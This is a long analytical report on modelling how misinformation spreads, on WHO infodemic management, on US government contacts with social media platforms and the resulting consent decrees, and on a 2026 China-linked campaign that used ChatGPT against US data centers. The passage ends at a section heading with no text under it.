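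A warning campaign can reduce a claim's spread even if it falls short of the threshold, the point at which an outbreak can't start. With an R0 of 1.47 and a warning that protects 20 percent of the whole population, for example, the claim still spreads, but the share of people who eventually post it falls from about 56 percent to about 22 percent.

Published simulations tend to assume much stronger warnings. *IPSR Model* (Rai, Sharma and Meena, 2025) adds prebunked people as a fourth group. Its main simulation assumes an R0 of 2.5 and makes prebunked people 90 percent less likely to become spreaders. Prebunking 37 percent of the population shrinks the outbreak but leaves the reproduction number at about 1.7, and preventing the outbreak would require 67 percent coverage. Another simulation assumes a 50 percent reduction, which would not prevent the outbreak even at full coverage.

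Their model also includes forgetting. Each day, the campaign effectively reaches 1 percent of unprotected people, and 2 percent of protected people forget what they learned. The protected share therefore levels off at a third, however long the campaign runs. Keeping it at 67 percent would require reaching 4 percent of unprotected people every day, indefinitely.

Timing matters as well, according to simulations by Kauk and colleagues. Without countermeasures, 77 percent of the susceptible people in their model eventually posted the 5G theory. They simulated early fact-checking, by which they mean presenting the facts preventively, and assumed that it would permanently convince up to 5 percent of susceptible people a week. When it began two weeks after the first hashtag, 16 percent posted the theory, compared with 43 percent when it began after six weeks. Deleting the posts of a quarter of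 the sharers each week was less effective, but delay made little difference, with 54 percent posting the theory when deletion began after two weeks and 55 percent when it began after six. Starting both measures early reduced the figure to 3 percent.

Kauk and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these rates arbitrarily. If a warning convinces one reader in five, a campaign would have to reach a quarter of all susceptible people each week to convince 5 percent of them weekly. It would also need to start within about 20 days, when fact-checkers may still be establishing the facts.

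### When someone pays for new cases

So far the claim has spread only between ordinary people. An influence operation adds sharers from outside, whether or not anyone passes the claim on. If an operator opens λ new accounts a day to share it, the second equation becomes dI/dt = βSI/N − γI + λ. When nobody is sharing the claim, I is zero and the first two terms vanish, but λ remains, so the number of sharers rises above zero at any level of protection.

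Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with travelers who arrive infected. *Quantifying the spread of communicable diseases with immigration of infectious individuals* (2023) explains that a model that includes these arrivals has no disease-free equilibrium, so the usual methods for calculating R0 don't work. *Impact of Infective Immigrants on COVID-19 Dynamics* concludes that a country can't eliminate the disease until infected people stop arriving.

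Even when the reproduction number after any warnings, R, is below 1, it determines how much the operator gets for his money. Each paid account leads an average of R people to share the story, who in turn lead R² others, and so on, for a total of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R). If R is 0.8, every paid account produces five sharers including itself. If R is 0.96, it produces 25, and the table's apparent successes can leave R that high. For example, giving everyone a warning with an E of 0.2 brings a claim with an R0 of 1.2 below the threshold, but only to 0.96. Measles behaves similarly. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* reports that after an outbreak at the Disney theme parks in California, 40 initial cases led to 91 more, although each case infected only 0.69 people on average.

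This formula also allows a rough comparison of prebunking with takedowns. Warning everyone at E = 0.2 would lower R from 0.8 to 0.64 and the total per paid account from 5 to about 2.8. A platform would get the same result by removing 44 percent of the operator's accounts before they posted. The effects of the two measures multiply, since takedowns reduce the number of paid accounts and prebunking reduces what each account achieves.

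Repetition can strengthen an operator's position. *Competing Social Contagions with Opinion Dependent Infectivity* (Sampson and Restrepo, 2024) models two rival beliefs in a population where each exposure moves a person's opinion slightly toward the belief, even if the person doesn't adopt it. A belief's reproduction number depends on the population's average opinion, which runs from −1 to 1. With one plausible setting of the model, the reproduction number rises from 0.8 in a neutral population to above 1 once average opinion passes 0.3. An operator could therefore keep promoting a claim that would otherwise die out until it spreads unaided. When the model includes steady recruitment from outside, the promoted belief either takes over completely or coexists with its rival, depending on the starting conditions.

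*Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and Shakkottai, 2013) shows that, on a finite network, an outside source of constant strength either hardly prolongs an epidemic or sustains it for a limited time. A source that grows with the number of infected people can sustain it far longer. An operator who puts more accounts behind the stories that catch on is therefore harder to outlast than one with a fixed schedule, and AI makes it cheap to add accounts.

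### Listening, triage and response

The word "infodemic" dates from 2003, when the journalist David Rothkopf used it for the flood of information about the SARS outbreak. Its modern use began on February 15, 2020, when Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of the WHO, told the Munich Security Conference, "We're not just fighting an epidemic; we're fighting an infodemic" (quoted in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*). The WHO later recommended a routine resembling disease control, in which staff listen for concerns, decide which ones matter and respond.

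The WHO built a platform called EARS (Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening), which collected public posts about COVID-19 from Twitter, forums, blogs and news comments in 30 countries. *Modeling infodemics on a global scale* (Loru, Delmastro and colleagues, 2026) compared the platform's daily totals from December 2020 to November 2023 with the course of the pandemic. A 1 percent rise in deaths in a country was associated with 0.16 percent more posts there, and a 1 percent rise elsewhere in the same WHO region with 0.26 percent more. People seem to have posted most when they saw the danger approaching, and knowing this would help a health ministry decide when to have its answers ready.

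EARS totals measure how much people talk, but there is no agreed threshold for how much is too much. Loru and colleagues note that the WHO defines an infodemic by an "overabundance" of information but gives no standard for measuring it. In *Infodemic Versus Viral Information Spread*, Cinelli and Gesualdo (2025) used Google searches to try to distinguish infodemics from ordinary viral topics. Interest in COVID-19 took about six weeks to peak and then stayed high, whereas interest in the death of Queen Elizabeth II spiked and vanished. They concede that the two can look the same in the early weeks, when an agency has to decide whether to act.

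Triage comes next, because answering an obscure rumor can spread it. The WHO recommends a risk matrix that rates each story as high, moderate or low risk according to its timing, its spread across platforms and the communities it affects. A claim that vaccines cause infertility would be high risk if the press and social media were spreading it during a pandemic. The tap water story would probably rate high too, since it concerns children and appears on fifty sites. The rating doesn't consider how many fake accounts are involved or who owns them, so an agency could answer the story well and still miss the operation behind it.

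Agencies seem to assess risk less often than they take other steps. John (2025), in *Understanding Interventions to Address Infodemics Through Epidemiological, Socioecological, and Environmental Health Models*, sorted 379 measures by the stage of disease control they resembled, with some measures in more than one category. Half aimed to prevent an infodemic, 19 percent involved listening, 7 percent assessed risk and 76 percent responded to one, mostly by checking facts, correcting claims and promoting reliable sources. Many of the risk assessments were vague about their criteria, which weakens accountability because outsiders can't contest a rating without knowing how the agency reached it.

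John also sorted the measures by whom they addressed and what they changed. Only 2 percent worked through personal relationships, such as an app that helps people discuss vaccines with friends, and 10 percent were public policies. Measures that added reliable information outnumbered those that reduced unreliable information by more than three to one. John considers this a gap, but it is the better imbalance from a free-speech perspective. Many toolkits had no obvious way of reaching the people they were for. The review counted a leaflet and a worldwide platform policy as one measure each, and it didn't test whether the measures worked.

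### The quarrel over the virus

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who questioned the prebunking games, have also criticized the analogy behind them. In *Comparing misinformation to a virus is neither accurate nor useful*, they and a third psychologist, Tina Seabrooke, argue that the analogy portrays people as passive and gullible. They report that participants in their own research told true news from false with up to 79 percent accuracy, and with 67 percent accuracy even when they believed they were guessing. They also object that talk of psychological vaccines may put off vaccine skeptics, who are among the people such programs most need to reach.

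Van der Linden answers that the critics ignored the mathematics. Modelers can adjust for rumors that spread after one exposure, for rumors that need several exposures from trusted people, and for people who are nearly immune. He also argues that a false claim can do harm without convincing anyone, since a frightening story about a vaccine can be enough to make a parent hesitate. He cites estimates that R0 is above 1 on most platforms and that some, such as Gab, have greater potential for infodemics.

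Those estimates are weaker support than he suggests. In the figures from Cinelli and colleagues, Gab had one of the lowest reproduction numbers of the five platforms. It stood out because posts linking to questionable outlets drew an average of 5.6 reactions there, against 1.4 for posts linking to reliable ones. The estimates also counted any post about COVID-19 as an infection, accurate or not.

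In their second article in The Skeptic, the critics accept the modeling but point out that researchers have fitted the same curves to hit songs and church membership. They also note that people who spread a great deal of misinformation often do so for money or popularity, which is not why people spread measles. This is a fair objection to the basic model, and modelers can meet it by adding the inflow λ. However, the model then has no threshold for a psychological vaccine to reach, which weakens the defenders' case. The size of E is still in dispute, and only trials can settle it, because the curve could fit equally well whether warnings worked well or hardly at all.

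Simon and Camargo (2023), in *Autopsy of a Metaphor*, criticize the word "infodemic" itself. They argue that it lumps together different kinds of behavior, such as searching, joking, worrying and lying, and that evidence for the phenomenon is patchy. The lack of an agreed measure of information overabundance supports their criticism. The term has also been spreading beyond health. Cinelli and Gesualdo suggest that wars, extreme weather and even the launch of ChatGPT might count as infodemics or something like them. This wider use matters if a government can claim special powers whenever it declares an infodemic.

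### Laws against rumors

Several governments claimed such powers in the spring of 2020. Hungary's parliament made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods or distorted truths that could obstruct the response to the pandemic. Police took in an opposition supporter for questioning over a Facebook post about emptied hospital beds and released him without charge. Hungary's Constitutional Court later limited the offense to statements that the speaker knew to be false or distorted. In the Philippines, an emergency law set a penalty of up to two months in jail for false information about COVID-19 that promoted panic or confusion. South Africa's regulations set a maximum of six months but required an intention to deceive, which gave people who were honestly mistaken much more protection than the Philippine law did.

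These laws required officials to know the truth early in an epidemic, when they are least likely to know it. Cinelli and Gesualdo point out that health agencies facing a new disease lack the established evidence they can use against, for example, rumors about the HPV vaccine. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about an illness resembling SARS. He died of COVID-19 the following month. His warning was about a real outbreak, but it had a high reproduction number and the authorities intervened early, as the simulations recommend.

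The 39 public policies in John's review came mostly from national governments, including those of Singapore, Egypt and Germany. The review classified them by level and function but didn't record whether anyone was punished under them. A separate count of prosecutions, convictions and later reversals would show whether such laws were used mainly against organized deceivers or against people who were angry or mistaken.

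### Reading everyone's posts

Infodemic management does not depend on identifying suspects, so it has no obvious limit on whose posts it collects. To estimate how common a fear is, an epidemiologist needs a sample of everyone, including people who have said nothing false. EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and political opinions, except information that a person has manifestly made public. A woman who asks on a public forum whether a vaccine affected her pregnancy has technically published the question, though she probably did not intend it for her government.

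Loru and colleagues used daily totals for each country, which carry little risk. The risk grows as agencies try to be more useful. Triage by affected community means sorting speakers by place, language or ethnicity. John would go further and group audiences by psychological traits, such as a tendency toward absolutist thinking, so that messages fit the people most receptive to misinformation. To do this with social media data, an agency would have to infer how individual citizens think, building the same kind of profile that an influence operation builds for the opposite purpose.

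France's limits on what VIGINUM may collect and how long it may keep the data would also suit a health agency. The agency could also count claims and discard account names on collection, withhold figures for groups small enough to identify, and publish its search terms. The most important rule would bar it from passing names to the police. In a country where people can be imprisoned for spreading a rumor, a listening program without that rule would supply evidence for prosecutions, and people with real questions about a vaccine would have good reason to stop asking them in places where a doctor might answer.

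## US government contacts with platforms, from cooperation to consent decree

In the United States, health and security agencies became defendants in the same lawsuit. After 2016, the FBI, the State Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) regularly contacted social media companies about posts and accounts that worried the agencies. During the pandemic, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did so too. Opponents called this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not lawfully restrict itself. By the end of 2025, the government had closed or cut back most of its offices working on foreign influence operations, and in March 2026 it agreed to a court order limiting how three agencies may treat five platforms.

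### What the agencies told the companies

The FBI created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 in response to Russian interference in the 2016 election. Its agents gave companies account names and other indicators from their investigations. In 2020 one such tip led Facebook to Peace Data, a supposedly independent left-wing news site. People connected to the Internet Research Agency ran it through invented editors with AI-generated faces and paid real freelance journalists to write for it as cover. Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages, which had only about 14,000 followers. The tip succeeded in exposing a small network.

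CISA, an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect election systems. In 2018 and 2020 it also forwarded complaints from state and local election officials to the platforms, a practice called switchboarding. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained 110 heavily redacted pages about such complaints, which its *New Records Detail Federal-State Censorship Coordination in 2020 Election* describes. State officials were sending posts they considered misinformation to CISA, to a nonprofit that the department funded and to a group of researchers. These complaints put ordinary speakers at more risk than the FBI's tips did, because they concerned a post's claims and its author could easily be an American voter. CISA had stopped forwarding them by the 2022 election.

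The State Department's Global Engagement Center had a mandate to counter foreign propaganda, partly by funding and promoting other organizations' tools. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) called this role important but warned that it risked censorship.

The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, has no investigators. In July 2021 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory urging platforms to act against health misinformation. The next day President Biden said that the platforms were "killing people". Facebook told the Surgeon General that it was "keen to find a way to deescalate", according to court findings quoted in the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. Biden could also ask Congress to change the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. Much of the speech at issue was sincere opinion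 about vaccines.

The contacts over the 2020 election took place while Donald Trump was president. IBTimes UK's *MAGA Allies Outraged To Discover Shadowy Deep State Censorship Apparatus* (2026), published in December, describes emails from 2020 in which officials in his first administration appear to forward requests that Twitter review and possibly delete accounts with alleged links to Russia. The emails don't prove that Russia controlled the accounts.

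### How a tip became a ticket

Election rumors often pass between foreign and domestic accounts, and no federal agency had clear authority over the domestic ones. In the summer of 2020, four research organizations led by the Stanford Internet Observatory formed the Election Integrity Partnership to fill that gap. The partnership organized its work as tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program used by software teams.

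A county clerk who saw a post giving the wrong date for voting could report it, and the report would become a ticket. The partnership also took tips from civil society groups and the Global Engagement Center, and it invited the Democratic and Republican national committees to send them. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent one about threatening emails that seemed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, but turned out to come from Iranians. The partnership's own analysts, mostly Stanford undergraduates, opened most of the tickets.

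An analyst would then check whether the post concerned the election process rather than politics in general. If not, she closed the ticket. Otherwise she looked for the same claim on other platforms, added the links to the ticket and tried to find where the claim had started. The research team could keep monitoring the claim or publish about it. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the team could also alert the company, which decided for itself what to do.

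*The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope. Platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the links it reported to them, labeled 21 percent, removed 13 percent and put a warning screen in front of 1 percent. Most removals were clear violations such as phishing and fake official accounts. DiResta has an interest in the outcome because she helped run the partnership and critics sued over its work. However, the partnership published these figures in March 2021, before the lawsuits.

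Critics dispute that the partnership was independent. Racket News' *Big Brother is Flagging You* quotes a July 31, 2020 email in which Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council, one of the four partners, wrote that they had set it up "at the request of DHS/CISA". CISA had said publicly that it did not found, fund or control the group. RealClearInvestigations (2023) reports that DiResta herself once spoke of "unclear legal authorities" and "very real First Amendment questions" about the gap the partnership filled. It portrays the arrangement as a way for DHS to censor secretly.

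The email is good evidence that CISA encouraged the project, and it makes the agency's denial look oversimplified. It doesn't show that CISA chose which posts to report. Kim Wyman, then a senior election security adviser at the agency, told PolitiFact that CISA does not censor speech and that platforms make their own decisions. Platforms took no action on 65 percent of the links, which supports her second point. Still, a company may give a student's report more weight if it knows that a federal agency wanted the project to exist.

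### Fifteen tips from the State Department

In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents that she said showed the Global Engagement Center had helped censor Americans. She said the Center wanted to act against domestic speech but had no authority to do so, and so outsourced the work to the partnership. She had first tried to leak the files to an online ally, who refused them and called them "nothingburgers".

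DiResta answers that the House Judiciary Committee had already published the tickets in 2023. The Center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, and the partnership raised nine of them with a platform. Thirteen of the 15 named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and the Center did not ask for anyone's removal in any of them. In its report, the committee called the Center one of the organizations most often tagged in the system, but the chart it cited shows the Center on 2.5 percent of tickets.

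Rogers relied heavily on ticket 556. Shortly before the election, edited clips from video calls run by the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, had spread online, and right-wing media presented them as preparations for a coup. An analyst at the Center came across the posts while looking for foreign accounts that promoted stories of election violence. The analyst wrote that possible links to Americans ruled out further investigation, but that foreign outlets were likely to pick up the story. Three days later, the analyst filed another ticket showing that Sputnik had done so.

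Rogers has a point about this ticket. An official who may not investigate a domestic post gets around that limit by handing it to a group that may, even if the motive was innocent and State Department lawyers had approved the Center's participation. But a single ticket does not amount to an operation. Rogers also cited 475,581 tweets about the calls, but that number does not measure censorship. The partnership counted those tweets after the election, from a historical database, to see how far the rumor had spread. The Center had not sent them to the partnership, and the partnership had not sent them to Twitter.

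RealClearInvestigations describes records of thousands of tweets and Facebook posts on subjects such as mail-in voting. That is compatible with DiResta's figures, since 13 percent of a few thousand links would be several hundred removals. The dispute is mostly over whether those removals, many of them of phishing pages and impostors, amount to government censorship, which depends on why the companies acted.

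### When persuasion becomes coercion

The leading Supreme Court case on jawboning is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Court treated its notices as censorship. In NRA v. Vullo (May 2024), the justices unanimously reaffirmed that officials may criticize speech and try to persuade a company to drop it, but may not threaten the company with government action to get the speech suppressed.

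Missouri, Louisiana and several people whose posts platforms had restricted sued the Biden administration in May 2022. In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, of a federal court in Louisiana, found that they would probably win and barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove protected speech. The Missouri Attorney General's statement, which comes from the winning side, quotes the judge's strongest findings. Doughty found that the White House had applied "unrelenting pressure" and that Facebook had told officials it was limiting the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination, even when they contained no "actionable misinformation" that would break its rules.

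Doughty also criticized the FBI over Hunter Biden's laptop. In 2020 the FBI had warned companies to expect foreign operations to leak hacked material. When the New York Post published emails from the laptop on October 14, Facebook asked the FBI about it. An agent declined to comment, although the FBI had held the laptop since December 2019. Twitter blocked links to the article and Facebook limited its spread, so the warning had helped suppress a genuine story weeks before an election.

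The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed the order and removed the State Department from it, finding no sign that the Global Engagement Center had flagged specific content for censorship. To separate persuasion from coercion, the judges considered an official's wording and tone, whether the company took the message as a threat, whether the official had authority over the company, and whether the message mentioned consequences. Under those factors, the White House's messages to Facebook look more coercive than a list of suspected Russian accounts. The court nevertheless held that the FBI had probably coerced platforms too, partly because a law enforcement agency's request carries weight however politely an agent words it.

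The Supreme Court reversed the order six to three in June 2024, in the case by then called Murthy v. Missouri. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would fix. According to *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026), the Court reasoned that platforms had their own motives for moderating and often used their own judgment, so the plaintiffs could not trace most restrictions to any official. Facebook, for example, had expanded its rules on COVID-19 claims before the White House began writing to it. Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist, came closest to showing such a link, but she could not show a substantial risk that the government would cause further restrictions.

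In her majority opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings seemed "clearly erroneous". He had written, for instance, that Twitter created a streamlined process for censorship requests after the White House bombarded it with them. The record showed that an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating one of Biden's granddaughters, and that Twitter had told him about a portal for such reports. The three dissenters thought that Hines had standing and that the pressure on Facebook was "blatantly unconstitutional". The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* repeats that phrase.

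The majority did not decide whether any official had broken the law. It sent the case back instead of dismissing it, and Doughty later allowed the plaintiffs to look for better evidence of standing. Anyone in their position would struggle to hold officials accountable, because a person whose post disappears sees only a notice from the platform, while the company and the government hold the emails that might explain the removal. Louisiana counts more than 20,000 pages of documents from this case, and they still weren't enough. If agencies published a log of their requests to platforms, with the reason and outcome for each, users could at least find out whether there was anything to sue over.

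### What the March 2026 decree requires

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, he signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censorship, which left the government's lawyers defending conduct he had condemned. Two of the original plaintiffs also joined the government. Jayanta Bhattacharya became head of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants, and Martin Kulldorff took a post in its parent department. The parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

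The *Consent Decree* entered by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana binds the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, with their employees and agents, for ten years. They may not threaten a platform with a legal, regulatory or economic penalty to make it remove protected speech or limit that speech's reach, including through algorithm changes. They also may not direct or veto a platform's moderation decisions on their own authority. The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, not TikTok.

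The decree protects only posts by the plaintiffs, who are Hines, the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, the website publisher Jim Hoft, and officials and agencies of Missouri and Louisiana when they act officially. The plaintiffs must give the federal agencies a list of their accounts. An earlier paragraph of the decree declares that "the Government" in general cannot make such threats, and Missouri's announcement quotes it as one of the decree's provisions. But Doughty can enforce only the later, narrower paragraphs.

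A second settlement followed in April. Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, had sued the State Department. They argued that its Global Engagement Center had promoted NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rated the outlets unreliable and so cost them advertising. NewsGuard said no State Department money had paid for those ratings, and no court ruled on whether the government was responsible for them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026) covers far more speech than the Louisiana one.

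| | Missouri v. Biden | Daily Wire v. State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA | The State Department, including its contractors |
| Until when | March 2036 | January 31, 2036 |
| Whose speech it protects | Three individuals and two state governments, on five platforms | Americans and domestic media outlets |
| What it prohibits | Threats of punishment, and directing or vetoing moderation | Using, recommending or funding tools meant to suppress, demonetize or fact-check that speech |
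| What it still allows | Giving platforms information they may use as they wish, and calling a post false | Working with foreign governments and NGOs against foreign threats, and criticizing speech |
| How plaintiffs enforce it | The agency gets 15 business days to fix a violation, then a judge can order it to withdraw its statements | The department gets 60 business days to investigate, with further rounds before anyone can go to court |

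Under the decree, CISA could still tell Facebook which of the fifty fake newspapers share a server, and the CDC could still announce that the chemical story is false. Facebook would be free to ignore both. If a CISA official threatened Facebook with an investigation unless it deleted the retired teacher's posts, the decree would not help the teacher, because she was not a plaintiff. The First Amendment would still apply, but she would have to prove standing, which Hines could not do. The decree also does not cover the White House or the FBI, which applied some of the pressure that most troubled the lower courts.

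Critics on opposing sides of the case consider the Missouri decree weak. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* argues that it prohibits conduct for which the Supreme Court found no evidence and permits what the agencies had actually been doing. Cowboy State Daily reports that the Brownstone Institute, which sympathizes with the plaintiffs, dismissed the government's concessions as "decorative". The Washington Post's editorial board, however, praised the decree as an example that future litigants can use against officials, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

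Neither settlement is a finding that censorship occurred. The decree lists censorship of posts about COVID-19, the laptop and the 2020 election as allegations, and a separate clause provides that nobody may treat the agreement as an admission. The Missouri announcement nevertheless claims that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored these posts. Two of the three subjects predate Biden's presidency. DiResta argues that a consent decree normally records a bargain between real opponents, but that in these cases the defendant wanted to lose. The Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, in the same week.

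### The offices that closed

Most of the offices had gone before the settlements came, so the decrees mainly restrict agencies that had already reduced this work.

| When | Office | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Global Engagement Center | Its legal authority ended on December 23, after Congress declined to extend it |
| February 2025 | FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
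| February and March 2025 | CISA's election work | The agency put staff on leave and cut funding for a center that shared threat warnings with election offices |
| April 2025 | The Global Engagement Center's successor at the State Department | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on the subject | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to fold its work into other offices |

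In September 2025 the State Department said it was also dismantling what remained of the Center's programs, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2025), which represented the two conservative outlets.

The Stanford Internet Observatory had already lost most of its capacity. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the partnership's researchers, who handed over thousands of documents and sat for hours of interviews. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued them in Hines v. Stamos. Stanford spent more than a million dollars responding to the investigations and lawsuits. In 2024 the observatory's leading researchers left as their contracts ended. DiResta describes the observatory as shut down, although the university said at the time that some work, such as research on child safety, would continue. A judge dismissed Hines v. Stamos in the summer of 2026, about two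 years after the leading researchers left, because years of document requests had failed to establish that the partnership caused any restriction on the plaintiffs' posts.

Pressure on individuals has continued. Rogers's August posts attacked several researchers, including Nina Jankowicz, who briefly led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. In *Government By and For the Trolls*, Jankowicz (2026) objects to a federal official using official social media accounts to go after private citizens. The Center's partners abroad face a greater danger. Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned the State Department that publishing unredacted messages could expose people in countries without fair courts to prison, torture or death. Disclosure is usually good for accountability, but careless disclosure here would harm people who had no part in the American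 dispute.

### Watching the 2026 midterms

With these offices closed, companies, journalists and academics did much of the public work of exposing foreign operations before the November 2026 elections. X announced its removal of suspected Chinese accounts in August. OpenAI exposed the Russian and Iranian false fronts in October, and Frenkel and colleagues reported on the autonomous campaigns. University teams such as the one at Clemson kept tracing Russian operations. The FBI could still investigate a foreign operation as a crime, but it no longer had a task force to turn such investigations into tips for platforms.

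Rogers welcomed X's announcement as a shift toward exposing propaganda instead of suppressing it. DiResta replied that old Twitter and the Stanford observatory had been exposing it for years. On August 26, days after Rogers published her files, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to study foreign propaganda, map bot networks and work with academics, which suggests the department still needed some of the Center's former work done.

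The clearest loss is the speed of official attribution. On October 24, 2024, a video appeared to show a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Trump. County officials called it fake the same day. The next day, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly attributed it to Russia, which gave newspapers and platforms a reason to treat it as a foreign operation. Bondi, Gabbard and CISA's leaders later closed or cut the units that specialized in this work.

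Some fakes got through in 2026, such as the one about James Talarico that chatbots repeated, but that doesn't prove the closures were to blame. Russian fakes also spread widely in 2024, when all of these offices except the Stanford observatory were at full strength, and a government statement would not necessarily have changed a chatbot's answer.

Nobody can estimate how much influence activity went unnoticed in 2026, because an estimate requires independent counts, and there are none. Until 2024, the government could have provided one count and outside researchers with platform data another. In 2026, most of the public evidence came from companies that often worked from one another's tips.

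## The 2026 campaign against US data centers

Some companies that expose foreign influence operations have a financial stake in the debates those operations target. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people in China had used ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to data centers. In August X announced that it had found suspected Chinese accounts spreading the same message. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both need data centers for their AI businesses, and most Americans don't want one nearby.

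### Cartoons about a power auction

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI links to the People's Republic of China (PRC). Users in one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for short comments and comic strips arguing that data centers raise ordinary families' electricity bills. Their source material included a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Fake accounts on X then posted the cartoons beside links to real news stories, with hashtags such as #capacityauction.

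The complaint about costs was reasonable. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that several posts linked to coverage of an auction by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The auction cleared at the price cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. At that price, a household that draws 2 kilowatts at peak would pay about $243 a year for capacity if its supplier passed on the whole cost. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in the year to February 2026 and will keep rising as companies build more data centers.

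The evidence for a Chinese origin is fairly strong. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and hid their location with VPNs. OpenAI concluded from work reports they uploaded that they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The same accounts asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", which an American worried about utility bills would have no reason to do. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. None of this shows that Beijing ordered the data center posts, and a contractor may have picked a topic that its clients would like.

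One work report described a plan for Facebook that was more ambitious than anything OpenAI found on X. The team would build believable personas around everyday life, combine ordinary posts with paid ads, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones.

OpenAI named the other group "Tech and Tariffs". Its users asked for cartoons attacking American trade policy that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. The prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the users' employer.

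Related accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI says is entirely false. None of these accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company connected them to the group by their behavior. They reposted the group's content, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other.

OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it stayed on one platform and most posts drew little or no visible engagement. But OpenAI's report also describes the Data Center Bandwagon material as posted on multiple platforms, which would fit Category Two. Radio Big Boy (2026) reports that the research firm Graphika found 119 fake accounts on ten platforms posting about AI and data centers and tied them to the Chinese network Spamouflage. If some of those accounts belonged to the same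 operation, OpenAI's rating was slightly too low, although posting on more platforms does not enlarge the audience if people ignore the posts.

### Investigator, target and customer

Unlike most companies that publish threat reports, OpenAI had a stake in the subject of the campaign. It was investigating people who had attacked its reputation and argued against the data centers it depends on. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* mentions a $500 billion data center in Ohio that OpenAI and Nvidia are backing. The threat report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", which is the industry's own argument for building more of it. TechSpot also objects to the statement that the accounts "claimed" data centers were raising prices, because the word implies doubt.

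However, OpenAI also published findings that weakened the industry's case. It gave the operation the lowest rating and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters, "The debate existed already," and said there was no sign that the operators had succeeded (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story on WNYC). If OpenAI had been set on blaming China for its unpopularity, it would probably have been less frank.

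The conflict of interest more likely affected which operations OpenAI chose to publicize. Five days before the report came out, pro-AI groups accused China-linked actors of using bots to stoke the backlash, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). OpenAI then published a case on that subject, although the operation had reached almost nobody. Outsiders can't tell whether the company looked equally hard for fake accounts that promote data centers.

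OpenAI defends reporting small operations on the grounds that they reveal an adversary's intentions. It cites a 2022 precedent, in which Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company, over a processing plant planned in Texas. China dominates the rare earths market, and the network later attacked Canadian and American competitors. This is a good reason to publish the data center case, but it doesn't make the case evidence about American public opinion.

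### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

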